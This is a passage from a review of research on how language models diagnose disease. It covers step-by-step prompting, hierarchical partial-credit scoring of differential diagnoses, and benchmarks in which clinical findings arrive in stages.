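Across the seven models, the average change is almost zero. On the published case reports alone, the step-by-step instruction helped two models, hurt four and made no difference to one. Some of the models may have reasoned without the instruction.

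Solved examples helped more than the step-by-step instruction on the emergency records. MedGemma scored 16.3% with the plain prompt, 18.4% with the step-by-step prompt, and 25.4% with a prompt containing five solved cases without reasoning. Many of the recorded diagnoses were broad labels, such as a fever of unspecified cause, and You and colleagues think the examples showed the model how specific an answer to give. A prompt that leads a model from a broad category to a precise disease could therefore lower its score on such a test even when its medical reasoning is sound.

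### What the instruction adds to a reasoning model

Three models in the table are general reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 8B, which You and colleagues ran in its "thinking" mode. With the step-by-step instruction, DeepSeek-R1 made roughly seven more correct diagnoses and GPT-5 mini roughly three fewer, each out of about 150 cases, while Qwen3 8B's results hardly changed. You and colleagues tested whether their own system beat these prompts, but not whether the two prompts differed from each other.

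Only DeepSeek-R1 improved enough to be interesting. Its improvement came mostly from patients with abdominal disease, where accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.6%. Five solved examples without any reasoning raised it further, to 87.8%. DeepSeek-R1 already reasons at length, so clarifying the task may have helped more than an instruction to think. On the published case reports, which cover a much wider range of diseases, the step-by-step instruction raised its accuracy only from 42.0% to 44.7%.

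GPT-5 mini scored 1.3 to 3.4 points lower with the instruction on all three sources. Each difference is one or two cases, so this is not good evidence that the instruction lowers scores. The results do suggest that a model that reasons by default is unlikely to show the large gains seen in 2022. An instruction about what to consider could still help, because a model may reason for a long time without considering the right disease.

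The system that You and colleagues built uses more specific instructions, although it is far more than a prompt. The model first lists three possible diagnoses, then plays several specialists. Each specialist changes a finding in the case and checks how much the model's confidence changes. For the knee patient, a specialist might remove the operation from the case and see whether the model then considers embolism much less likely. The specialists discuss the results, and if they cannot agree, the same model acts as a judge and chooses among the original three diagnoses.

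This raised DeepSeek-R1's average from 48.7% with the step-by-step prompt to 55.2%, and GPT-5 mini's from 48.5% to 62.1%. The system uses many more requests than a single prompt, so some of the gain could come from extra computation. Taking a vote among three step-by-step answers did not reproduce the gain, as GPT-5 mini scored only 50.5%. MDAgents, an earlier system in which agents discuss the case, raised GPT-5 mini's score to 58.1% without altering any findings, which suggests that discussion accounted for much of the improvement on that model. But MDAgents lowered DeepSeek-R1's score to 46.7%, so discussion does not reliably help.

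You et al. consider the altered findings the most important part of their system. Without them, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on 30 case reports fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, a loss of six cases. Those 30 cases were probably not typical, because the complete system scored only 22.7% with the same model on the full set of 100. Also, if none of the three diagnoses from the first step is correct, the judge has no right answer to choose, however good the discussion was.

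How well models diagnose depends heavily on what they are given. In Chai and Zomorrodi's study, GPT-4o chose the correct final diagnosis 98.4% of the time, but it had all the test results, the correct answers to the earlier questions about the patient, and a list of options. GPT-5 mini, a newer model, had to name the disease in published case reports without options. It was right in about half of them with either simple prompt, and in 66.0% with the multi-agent system. On the emergency records, which had vague labels, it was right only 18% to 27% of the time.

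DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini both date from 2025, and GPT-5 mini was a cheaper model even then. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger in general and would probably score higher on the same cases. Published case reports may also be in a model's training data, which would inflate its score under every prompt. If a model has memorized the answer to a case, we can learn little from that case about whether step-by-step reasoning helps.

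## What step-by-step prompting does on clinical records and images

People who write exam questions and published case reports usually know the diagnosis, include the findings that matter and leave out most of the rest. In a hospital record for the knee patient, by contrast, the operation might appear only as an abbreviation in a surgeon's note, the breathlessness in a nurse's entry a week later, and an old pneumonia in a history that several doctors had copied forward. Perhaps nobody examined the calf. A model has to find the relevant facts in such a record, or detect them in an X-ray, before it can reason about them.

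Step-by-step prompting has lowered scores on clinical records and images more often than it has raised them. The experiments used general step-by-step prompts, and none told the model to start with broad diagnostic categories.

### A comparison of 95 models

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, of 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from hospital records, case reports and online consultations. The study compared two zero-shot prompts. One required an answer in a set format and included the instruction "DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". The other required the model to solve the task "in a step-by-step fashion" and give a detailed analysis before the result.

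With the step-by-step prompt, average scores fell for 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points out of 100 (44.2 to 40.7) and DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 (44.2 to 42.1). BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, lost 9.6, nearly half its score. The other 13 gained at most 2.2 points, and ten of them gained less than 1. The prompt's wording doesn't explain the drop. The researchers wrote four more pairs of prompts, including one that asked for reasoning "as a clinician would", and tried them on four large models. Every score fell, by 1.2 to 3.4 points.

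Wu and colleagues also report that weaker models lost more. This is true of losses as a share of a model's score, which averaged 5.8% in the top fifth of models and 9.9% in the bottom fifth. In points, however, the published scores show a larger average loss in the top fifth (about 2.4) than in the bottom fifth (about 1.9), because the weaker models had lower scores to begin with.

Reasoning itself is not necessarily harmful. The 95 models included eight Qwen3 models that the researchers ran twice, with built-in reasoning on and off. The table shows the average scores for four of them.

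| Model | Reasoning off, answer only | Reasoning off, step by step | Reasoning on, answer only | Reasoning on, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

With the answer-only prompt, turning on built-in reasoning raised all eight models' scores by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Adding the step-by-step instruction then lowered the scores of seven. These models reasoned under both prompts, so the presence of reasoning can't explain the drop.

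One possible explanation is the format of the answer. In *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that supplied the tasks, the scoring program either treats an answer that breaks the required format as empty or replaces it with a random label. A model can therefore analyse a case correctly and still lose the point. Solved examples, which show the format as well as the task, helped much more than the instruction to reason. With five of them in the prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved, and GPT-4o's score rose from 44.2 to 52.6.

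### Reasoning length and medical concepts

To find where step-by-step prompting lowered scores most, Wu and colleagues took four models, grouped the cases by the length of the written reasoning, and compared each group's score with the answer-only score on the same cases. GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5% on the cases with its shortest reasoning to 15% on those with its longest. Using the same cases partly accounts for hard cases leading to longer reasoning. But the study didn't vary the length of reasoning for a given patient, so longer reasoning may accompany larger losses without causing them.

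*BRIDGE* reports a seemingly opposite result: longer responses went with better classification of English texts across large recent models. Both findings can be true because *BRIDGE* compares different models, while the other finding compares different cases for the same model. A model that writes more than others may be better overall and still do worst on the cases where it writes most.

The researchers also used a program to pick out the medical concepts in each note and in the model's reasoning. For example, the knee patient's note might contain four concepts: breathlessness, chest pain, knee replacement and high blood pressure. The reasoning might include the first three and add pneumonia and embolism. Coverage is the share of the note's concepts that appear in the reasoning, here three out of four, or 75%. Overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number that appear in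 either text, here three out of six, or 50%. Step-by-step prompting did less damage when either coverage or overlap was high.

This too is a correlation, and the overlap measure suits fact extraction better than diagnosis. Reasoning should stick to the note when the task is to extract facts from it, but a differential diagnosis has to include diseases that the note doesn't mention, and each of them lowers the overlap. In the example, the model would have scored higher by leaving out embolism. Coverage is a better guide for diagnosis because it doesn't penalise such additions.

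Numbers and laboratory abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count, were more common in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. They may have confused the models, or they may just be more frequent in difficult tasks.

### How much of this concerns diagnosis

The 87 tasks include diagnosis, extracting drug names, assigning codes, answering patients' questions and summarising notes. The overall score averages quite different measures. For summaries and answers to questions, it counts how many words match a reference text. With the answer-only prompt, GPT-4o scored 69.2 on classification, which includes diagnosis, and 8.6 on coding. *BRIDGE* contrasts DeepSeek-R1's 92 on US licensing exam questions with its 44.2 on these tasks. Because the two figures measure different things, the gap is only weak evidence of how much worse the model is at diagnosing real patients, though real records are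 surely harder.

Several of the tasks would be useful for judging a category-first prompt. Two come from DiReCT, a set of hospital notes with a tree of diagnoses for each disease. Three others use one set of records and ask for an ICD-10 chapter, then a smaller group, then an even smaller one. Wu and colleagues do not report separate scores for the diagnostic tasks with and without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o's loss of 3.5 points is an average across clinical text work, so its loss on diagnosis could be larger, smaller or zero.

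The error analysis covers two diagnostic tasks, one of them based on DiReCT, and a third task, predicting whether a patient will die. OpenAI's o3 model checked four models' written reasoning for hallucination (claims that the record or medical knowledge doesn't support), omission of important facts, and incomplete reasoning.

| Share of answers with this error, % | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Me-LLaMA 70B |
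|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7.7 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| Omission | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 87.8 |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 96.8 |

A clinical expert checked a random sample of 200 judgments and agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 had flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many errors o3 missed. The expert also noticed models treating a past illness as a current one, a mistake that is more likely with a record than with a vignette.

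These errors do not explain the lower scores very well. GPT-4o's reasoning had by far the fewest errors, yet it lost 3.5 points across all the tasks, while Me-LLaMA, whose reasoning was nearly always incomplete, lost 3.0. The comparison is rough because the error counts cover only three tasks. Answer-only replies also contain no reasoning to inspect, so we can't tell whether a model would have misread the same facts when giving only an answer.

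### Four prompts for patients with diabetes

In *Real-world performance of open-source large language models in diabetes diagnosis*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on the discharge summaries of 11,329 patients from one hospital in China, with the admission diagnosis removed. They compared four prompts: a plain question, one that added a reference guide, one that listed diagnostic criteria, and one that asked for step-by-step analysis before the answer. The effect of the step-by-step prompt depended on the diagnosis.

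For metabolic syndrome, step-by-step prompting gave the best average F1 scores in both Chinese and English. The diagnosis requires three of five findings: a large waist, high blood sugar, high blood pressure, high triglycerides (a blood fat) and low HDL cholesterol. Checking them one by one is an obvious way to avoid missing any. However, the highest single F1 score, 0.650, came from the prompt that listed the criteria.

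For diabetic kidney disease, step-by-step prompting mostly made results worse, and the best F1, reached with the reference guide, was only 0.570. Doctors diagnose this condition from protein in the urine that persists for over three months, after ruling out other kidney diseases. The two usual urine measurements were missing from 64% and 59% of the records, and reasoning cannot recover missing results, although a model could flag that they are missing.

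The third task was to name the type of diabetes. The plain question scored best on average across models, and using it, DeepSeek-V3 was right for 95.2% of patients. But 90.5% of the patients had type 2, so always answering "type 2" would do nearly as well. DeepSeek-V3 mistook 61% of gestational cases and 42% of cases of the rarer specific types for type 2. The English step-by-step prompt improved its recognition of the uncommon types and gave the best F1 when every type counted equally. That may matter more than a small difference in overall accuracy to a doctor who wants a reminder of unlikely diagnoses.

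In a separate test, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 list the diagnostic criteria it found in each record. It still misdiagnosed about half of the patients for whom it counted at least three criteria for metabolic syndrome. They attribute this to faulty reasoning, but errors in the answer key may also contribute. The key came from a keyword search of the admission diagnosis, so a patient who met three criteria would be labeled as not having metabolic syndrome if the doctor had not written the term.

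### Images

With images, the model must put what it sees into words before it can reason in words. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, compared asking for "a single word or phrase" with asking models to "reason step by step" on five sets of questions about medical images. Step-by-step prompting lowered the average score of all seven models. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 72.1% to 67.0%, and Hulu-Med, a medical model, from 76.4% to 62.1%. Only one of the 35 combinations of model and question set improved, by less than a tenth of a point. The wording might explain part of the gap, because asking for a word or phrase may produce answers closer to the expected ones.

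The researchers think the models misdescribe the image and then reason from that description. Blurring the images did hurt step-by-step answers more than direct ones. They also gave four models the location of the relevant area and a description from a stronger model. On one question set, this closed the gap for Qwen3-VL, whose step-by-step score rose from 66.2% to 84.5% and direct score from 71.9% to 84.4%. Hulu-Med's step-by-step score remained about 11 points below its direct score. The result supports their explanation, though a good enough description may contain the answer and leave little to reason about. Models have a similar weakness with heart tracings. In *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (2026), models usually chose the right criterion to check, but most general models got the first diagnosis right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

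Asking for a description first can help when the details are subtle. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models from late 2024 on 177 laboratory images. A plain prompt asked for the diagnosis, meaning the name of the cell, particle or parasite. A two-step prompt first asked for details such as size, shape and colour. On blood smears, the two-step prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash from 64.1% to 72.4% and ChatGPT-4o from 61.5% to 70.5%. On urine and parasite images, the gain was under 2%, and some results got worse.

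With the two-step prompt, ChatGPT identified seven more of the 78 smears correctly. Even if the prompt made no correct answers wrong, an exact test would give a p-value of about 0.016, so the reported p < 0.01 looks too strong. The task was also easier than real laboratory work because an arrow marked the object to identify, which removed the need to search for it, much as the writer of a vignette selects the relevant findings in advance. Technologists scored close to 100% on the task.

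Byun, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time-Scaling for Zero-Shot Diagnosis with Visual-Language Reasoning*, separated the two steps completely. A small Llama model described the image, and in a second request a language model made a diagnosis from the description alone. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) for detecting bowel cancer in tissue samples and diabetic eye disease in photographs. AUC is the chance that the method rates a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

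| Prompt | Bowel, 1 answer | Bowel, 16 answers | Eye, 1 answer | Eye, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.557 | 0.562 | 0.607 | 0.707 |
| Step by step | 0.475 | 0.529 | 0.580 | 0.672 |
| Describe, then diagnose | 0.544 | 0.653 | 0.570 | 0.705 |

The direct question did best on both tasks when the model gave one answer per image. Describing the image first helped only with bowel tissue, and only when the researchers combined 16 descriptions. Ordinary step-by-step prompting did worse than the direct question throughout. All the scores are low, as one might expect from a small general model, so they are more useful for comparing the prompts than for judging what current systems can do.

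Byun and colleagues also found that asking the model neutrally to describe the image worked better than asking only for features linked to the suspected disease. They believe that naming a disease, such as pneumonia, makes the model more likely to report signs that aren't in the image. A category-first prompt could carry the same risk if the model named categories before describing the image.

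## How often models get the category right and the disease wrong

If a patient has influenza, a model that suggests pneumonia has made a smaller mistake than one that suggests migraine, but top-*k* accuracy counts both as misses. Several research groups have tried to give partial credit for near misses, usually by measuring how close the suggested and correct diagnoses are in a tree of diseases. Their results matter for a category-first prompt because naming a category is a good first step only if models usually get it right. However, none of these tests used such a prompt, and their scores are easy to misread.

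### Counting shared ancestors

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, proposed a measure that compares a model's whole list of diagnoses with a reference list. It works in three steps:

1. A program converts each diagnosis into an ICD-10 code. It retrieves the 15 most similar entries in the classification, and GPT-4o picks one.
2. The program adds every ancestor of each code, up to the chapter, to both the model's list and the reference list.
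3. It counts the codes that the two enlarged sets share.

For patient *i*, let C_i be the enlarged reference set and Ĉ_i the enlarged set from the model. Over *N* patients, the hierarchical versions of precision, recall and F1 are

HDP = (1/N) Σ_i |C_i ∩ Ĉ_i| / |Ĉ_i|

HDR = (1/N) Σ_i |C_i ∩ Ĉ_i| / |C_i|

HDF1 = 2 × HDP × HDR / (HDP + HDR)

where ∩ means "codes in both sets" and the upright bars mean "number of codes".

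Suppose the correct diagnosis is influenza (J11) and the model offers only pneumonia (J18). Each disease is counted along with its section and chapter, which are J09–J18 and J00–J99 for both. The two sets share two of their three codes, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. A guess of migraine would score 0 because migraine is in the nervous system chapter and shares no codes with influenza. The table shows scores for some other single guesses, calculated the same way.

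| Correct diagnosis | Model's guess | Shared levels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza (J11) | Pneumonia (J18) | Chapter, section | 0.67 |
| Influenza (J11) | Migraine (G43) | None | 0 |
| Pulmonary embolism (I26) | Varicose veins (I83) | Chapter | 0.33 |
| Pulmonary embolism (I26) | Pneumonia (J18) | None | 0 |
| Stroke from a blocked artery (I63) | Stroke from a bleed (I61) | Chapter, section | 0.67 |

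Closeness in ICD-10 is not the same as medical closeness. For the knee patient, pneumonia is a sensible suggestion, but only varicose veins gets credit, even though it would explain nothing. Mistaking a bleed in the brain for a blocked artery gets as much credit as mistaking influenza for pneumonia, although the first mistake could lead doctors to give a clot-dissolving drug that kills the patient.

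On this measure, a model can also score higher by naming only the category than by naming the wrong disease within it. If a model answered "respiratory disease" for the influenza patient, and the program matched this to the chapter, precision would be 1, recall 0.33 and F1 0.50. A guess of asthma, which is in the same chapter but a different section, would have an F1 of 0.33.

The conversion to codes seems reliable enough, since it matched clinicians' choices for 94 of 101 diagnoses. Four of the seven errors were still correct one level up. Lim and colleagues argue that the errors hardly matter because all seven were, but their own list includes three exceptions. The program twice put kidney injury from a drug in the wrong section, and it once coded "transient fatigue" as a form of heat illness, which is in a different chapter.

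### What 22 models scored

Lim and colleagues asked 22 models for the five most likely diagnoses of 730 synthetic patients. The zero-shot prompt told the models to output only the list, so the results are for direct answers, not chain-of-thought. The score was about 60% for ICD-10 chapters, 40% for sections, 30% for categories and 10–20% for subcategories. The researchers conclude that models often get the broad clinical picture right even when they miss the exact disease.

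The 60% figure measures the overlap between two sets of chapters, not the chance that a model names the right chapter. It can be low even when the model has found the patient's disease. In one of the published cases, the reference list covered respiratory disease, infections and tumours, while GPT-4o's list covered respiratory disease, circulatory disease and a chapter for symptoms. GPT-4o had named the exact disease, but its chapter score was 33% because the lists shared only one of their three chapters. The 60% therefore can't be used as the category accuracy in the break-even rule for category-first prompts.

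A better estimate comes from the ordinary top-5 accuracy in the same test. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found the patient's actual disease in 61% to 84% of the lists, depending on the model. If those judgments were right, the models included the right chapter at least that often, because a list that contains the disease also contains its chapter. They could then have had the right chapter but the wrong disease in at most 16% of cases for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, and 39% for the worst, Gemma 3 4B. The published results don't show how many of those misses were in the right chapter. These figures also allow five guesses per patient, so they are weak evidence about a model that commits to one category.

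Some of the decline from chapter to subcategory comes from the measure itself, because two diagnoses that match at a low level also match at every level above it. A model may also reach a chapter score of 60% with little understanding of the patient. The patients come from *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022), a dataset built around 49 diseases linked to cough, sore throat or breathing problems. Of the 730 reference lists, 532 appear to include a respiratory disease, 454 a circulatory one and 248 an infection. If so, a program that answered "respiratory, circulatory, infectious" for every patient, without reading the case, would score roughly 57% at the chapter level.

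The reference lists also have weaknesses. A commercial rule-based program produced them, although doctors had vetted it for use with real patients. Fansi Tchango and colleagues discarded any synthetic patient whose disease the program failed to list. They also deleted the program's suggestions that fell outside the 49 diseases, an average of 1.8 per patient. A model that made one of the deleted suggestions would lose points even though the program had made it too.

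### Whether the measure picks better lists

MediPhi, a small medical model, ranked 20th of 22 by top-5 accuracy but 2nd by HDF1. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary scores undervalue models trained on medicine.

The evidence is weaker than the jump suggests. All 22 models scored between 0.29 and 0.37, and the models ranked second to fifth were within 0.0043 of each other. The published table gives no margins of error. Claude Sonnet 4 came first by both measures. Medical training raised MediPhi's score by 3.4 points over the model it was built from. It raised MedGemma's score by only 0.9 points, and lowered its score on respiratory disease by 2.5.

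The case in which GPT-4o found the disease was that of a 48-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis and rheumatoid arthritis. The correct diagnosis was bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways.

| Reference list | GPT-4o | MediPhi |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchiectasis | Bronchiectasis | Pneumonia |
| Bronchitis | Bleeding in the lung | Bronchitis |
| Tuberculosis | Chronic obstructive lung disease | Tuberculosis |
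| Lung tumour | Pulmonary embolism | Pulmonary embolism |
| Fluid in the lungs | Pneumonia | Lung cancer |

MediPhi scored 0.57 although its list omitted the correct diagnosis, while GPT-4o scored 0.21 despite naming it first. MediPhi's enlarged set shared 8 codes with the reference set, and GPT-4o's shared 3. Lim and colleagues defend this result because MediPhi's list was more coherent given the patient's history. Their defense is reasonable if the list is meant to remind a doctor of alternatives, since MediPhi listed three of the reference diseases and GPT-4o only one. But MediPhi's list would not have shown the doctor which disease the patient had.

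Both models also lost points for suggesting pulmonary embolism, which was not on the reference list. MediPhi would have scored 0.64 if it had left embolism out. Because omitting a dangerous disease can raise the score, this kind of scoring needs a separate safety check. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) cites H-DDx's partial credit but includes such a check, giving the lowest mark to a differential that misses a critical diagnosis the evidence already pointed to.

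Another published case shows how ICD-10 separates diseases that a doctor would consider together. A 62-year-old woman with osteoporosis had coughing fits and severe chest pain. Her reference list contained a broken rib, bronchitis, whooping cough, pulmonary embolism and a heart attack, which could all explain her symptoms but come from four ICD-10 chapters. COVID-19 has a similar problem because its code, U07.1, is outside the respiratory chapter. If the correct diagnosis were influenza, a guess of COVID-19 would score no better than a guess of an unrelated disease such as migraine.

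Lim and colleagues plan to test on real records whether HDF1 agrees with clinical usefulness. Until someone does, a higher score means that a list of diagnoses is closer to the reference in ICD-10, but it may not be more useful to a doctor.

### Stricter rules for near misses

Other researchers attach conditions to partial credit. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts a broader code than the correct one, such as I23 for I23.1. But when the model has to choose its own tests, the broader code counts only if the model ordered a relevant test, so that it can't earn credit for a lucky vague guess. *MTDiag* (2026) separates answers that are too general from answers in the wrong category and treats a match with one of the patient's secondary diagnoses as a near miss.

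*SkinFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored skin diagnoses based on treatment and safety. A broader category counts as correct if it would lead to much the same treatment, but "dermatitis" and "skin cancer" are too broad to count. An answer gets no credit if it names a different disease under the same parent category, or if it confuses benign with malignant disease or infectious with non-infectious disease. Under these rules, a diagnosis of pneumonia would score 0 for a patient with influenza, whereas H-DDx gives it 0.67.

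GPT-5.2's first answer was acceptable for only 18.2% of 1,000 skin images, even though useful categories counted as acceptable. At least one of its first six answers was acceptable for 42.9% of the images. Liu and colleagues did not report exact matches separately, so it is unclear how many of the acceptable answers were categories.

An automated judge may not apply partial credit consistently. In *DermoGPT*, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared models' written answers with a reference and gave up to 100 points for how closely the diagnosis matched. In the published examples, four answers misdiagnosed a benign mark as melanoma. They received 10, 50, 50 and 70 points, and the 10 and the 70 were for the same image. Under the rules in *SkinFlow*, all four would score zero. An unnecessary biopsy is less harmful than a missed melanoma, which might justify partial credit, but it's hard to see why scores for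 the same mistake should differ so much.

### Skin diseases level by level

*DermoGPT* has a test that comes closer to working down from a category. The researchers combined 14 collections of skin images and arranged the diagnoses into 9 broad classes and 325 specific diseases. They then wrote three kinds of multiple-choice test, with 2,000 items each:

- **Four diseases:** the model chooses the diagnosis from four specific diseases, usually including close relatives of the correct one.
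- **Broad groups:** the model chooses one of 25 groups, formed by merging the 325 diseases.
- **Level by level:** the model chooses a broad class, then a narrower group within it, and finally a disease.

The table gives the scores as percentages. The last row comes from two dermatology clinicians, who answered a random sample of 100 cases per test.

| Model | Four diseases | Broad groups | Level by level |
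|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6 | 47.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.5 | 34.8 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.4 | 34.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.2 | 45.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 47.9 | 51.7 | 51.2 |
| DermoGPT | 90.3 | 64.6 | 79.1 |
| Clinicians | 85.0 | 77.0 | 87.5 |

The columns don't show whether GPT-4o mini and Claude do better when they work down from a category, or whether Qwen3-VL does worse, because the tests offer different numbers of options. Random guessing would score 25% on the test with four diseases and 4% on the one with 25 groups. This may be why most models, and the clinicians, did worse with the broad groups, which should otherwise be easier than telling similar diseases apart. Neither of these tests has the model choose from all 325 diseases at once, which would be the natural comparison for the level-by-level test.

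The level-by-level score is also ambiguous. The researchers measured the accuracy of each step and of the whole path, but the published table has a single figure with no indication of which it is. If Gemini's 70.3% is the accuracy of each step, the model would complete only about 35% of three-step paths correctly, assuming independent errors.

It is also unclear what happened in the test after a model chose the wrong category. In the training conversations the researchers wrote, the user corrects a wrong category and continues from the right one. If the test did the same, a model that chose wrongly would fail only that step and could still reach the right diagnosis. In ordinary use, nobody is there to correct the model. Scores within one column are still comparable, and general models scored well below clinicians at working down the tree.

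Two other skin projects show how much a score depends on the way researchers define the categories. *Skin-R1* (2025) also has a "hierarchical diagnosis" test, but its wrong options are the broader categories above the correct disease, so a model that chose the right category would be marked wrong. *SkinGPT-X* (2026) re-sorted a public image collection from 23 categories into 498 because the original categories often grouped clinically distinct diseases together. General models did much worse with the finer labels.

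### Rewarding closeness in training

DermoGPT's developers also used the tree to train their model. They had it write several answers to each question, scored the answers, and adjusted the model to make the better ones more likely. Part of the score was the similarity between the predicted and correct paths through the tree:

S = 2 × (levels the two paths share) ÷ (levels in the predicted path + levels in the correct path)

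For a single guess, this is the same as H-DDx's F1. Without this term, the model would get no more reward for a diagnosis in the right class than for one in an unrelated class, and would learn little from questions it nearly always got wrong. The term also increased the reward for describing the image accurately when the diagnosis was closer to the correct one, which made it harder for the model to earn reward with a stock description and a careless diagnosis.

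Removing the similarity term lowered scores on all four tests of written description and reasoning, by 0.5 to 9.2 points. The researchers did not report multiple-choice diagnosis scores without the term, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding closeness produced better diagnoses. The whole training stage raised the level-by-level score only from 77.9% to 79.1%, and the broad-group score from 64.3% to 64.6%.

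### When the category is enough

A correct category is useful by itself when every likely disease in it calls for the same next step, such as referral to a particular specialist. If a model classifies the knee patient's problem as lung disease and recommends a lung specialist, the specialist will probably consider embolism. The referral would be reasonable even though H-DDx would score "lung disease" as 0 for this patient.

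The same answer is less useful for choosing tests. "Lung disease" might lead a doctor to order a chest X-ray, which can look normal with an embolism. Doctors order the scan that shows the clot only if they suspect one. The answer is no use for choosing treatment, because pneumonia needs antibiotics and an embolism needs drugs that prevent clotting.

Measuring referral directly therefore makes more sense than inferring it from a diagnostic score. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage* treats urgency, referral and diagnosis as separate tasks. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* also measures referral to the right clinic separately from urgency, for 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The two best of its seven models agreed with the physicians' urgency rating for 61.7% of patients.

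Judging urgency may be a more realistic goal for models than making an exact diagnosis, but they don't yet do it reliably. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, tested five models on real requests for a dermatologist's opinion, drawn from 5,811 hospital cases. From the photographs alone, GPT-4.1 included the right diagnosis in its first three suggestions in 24.7% of cases and recognised 36% of the severe ones. Adding the referring doctor's notes raised these figures to 38.9% and roughly 55–65%, partly because some of the notes already suggested a diagnosis.

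Even the best model in that study, LLaVA-Med, missed more than a quarter of severe cases. The share of severe cases caught doesn't measure how many mild cases a model wrongly flags, so a model that called every rash urgent would get a perfect score. A broad category can't replace a judgement of urgency, because most categories contain both mild and dangerous diseases. A collapsed lung and a mild chest infection are both respiratory, but only the collapsed lung may need treatment within minutes.

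## What happens when the first category is wrong

A wrong first category does lasting harm only if the model keeps it after new findings point elsewhere. Calling the knee patient's problem "lung disease" would matter little if the model switched to a clot when told that the calf was swollen. Several studies from 2026 test this by giving models a case in stages, or by making them ask for each finding. Their estimates of how often models recover from a bad start range from never to nearly always, but none of the studies used a category-first prompt.

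### Cases that unfold in stages

*ASCENT* comes closest, because its correct answers can be either diseases or whole body systems. The researchers split 1,238 questions from the US medical licensing exam into the sections of a hospital record, such as the patient's own account, the physical examination and the laboratory results. Each section after the opening complaint has its own "impression", the disorders or systems a doctor should suspect at that point. Physicians revised AI-written drafts of these impressions and the reasons for them. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has extreme fatigue and joint pain. The impression is autoimmune disease after her own account, and it narrows after her blood tests to antiphospholipid syndrome, an autoimmune disorder that makes blood clot too easily.

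This produced 3,078 problems, and the researchers kept 305 of them for testing. In the main test, the model receives the findings so far and the physicians' earlier impressions, then gives the next impression. One zero-shot prompt asks for the impression alone, and another asks for a reason first. The table shows F1 scores, for which GPT-4.1 decided which impressions matched. The scores by stage are for the prompt that asks for the impression alone.

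| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 onwards | Overall | Overall, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
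| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on ASCENT | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Nearly every model did worst at the first stage, when it had little more than the patient's account. Sparse findings often support more than one reasonable impression, so some of these misses may be differences of opinion. The researchers did not measure how well other physicians would score.

Writing a reason first had mixed effects. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.53 to 0.57 and o3-mini fell from 0.72 to 0.69, but these changes could be due to chance because each score has a margin of error of about ±0.05. The original Qwen2.5 32B rose from 0.43 to 0.58, which is too large a gain to be chance. It may have gained more because it does not reason by default, although GPT-4o doesn't either and gained only 0.02, and the two Qwen3 models gained 0.08 and 0.09 with their built-in reasoning on.

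GPT-5.2 scored low partly because it listed more possibilities than o3-mini and lost points for the extra ones. It found 65% of the physicians' impressions, not far below o3-mini's 71%, but only 44% of the impressions it gave were correct, compared with 72% for o3-mini. A doctor could reasonably prefer the longer list for a patient who might have an embolism.

The judge, GPT-4.1, sorted wrong impressions into three types: too specific, too broad and unrelated. ASCENT includes 313 judgments that appear to describe o3-mini, because they match its precision. GPT-4.1 marked 225 as correct, 51 as too specific, 24 as too broad and 13 as unrelated. When the earlier impressions were right, then, the model rarely gave one from an unrelated part of medicine. Its most common mistake was to name a disease too early, as when a model answers "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" and the physicians have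 written only "respiratory disorder". The disease may later turn out to be right. GPT-5.2, acting as a second judge, accepted 21 of the 51 "too specific" answers as correct.

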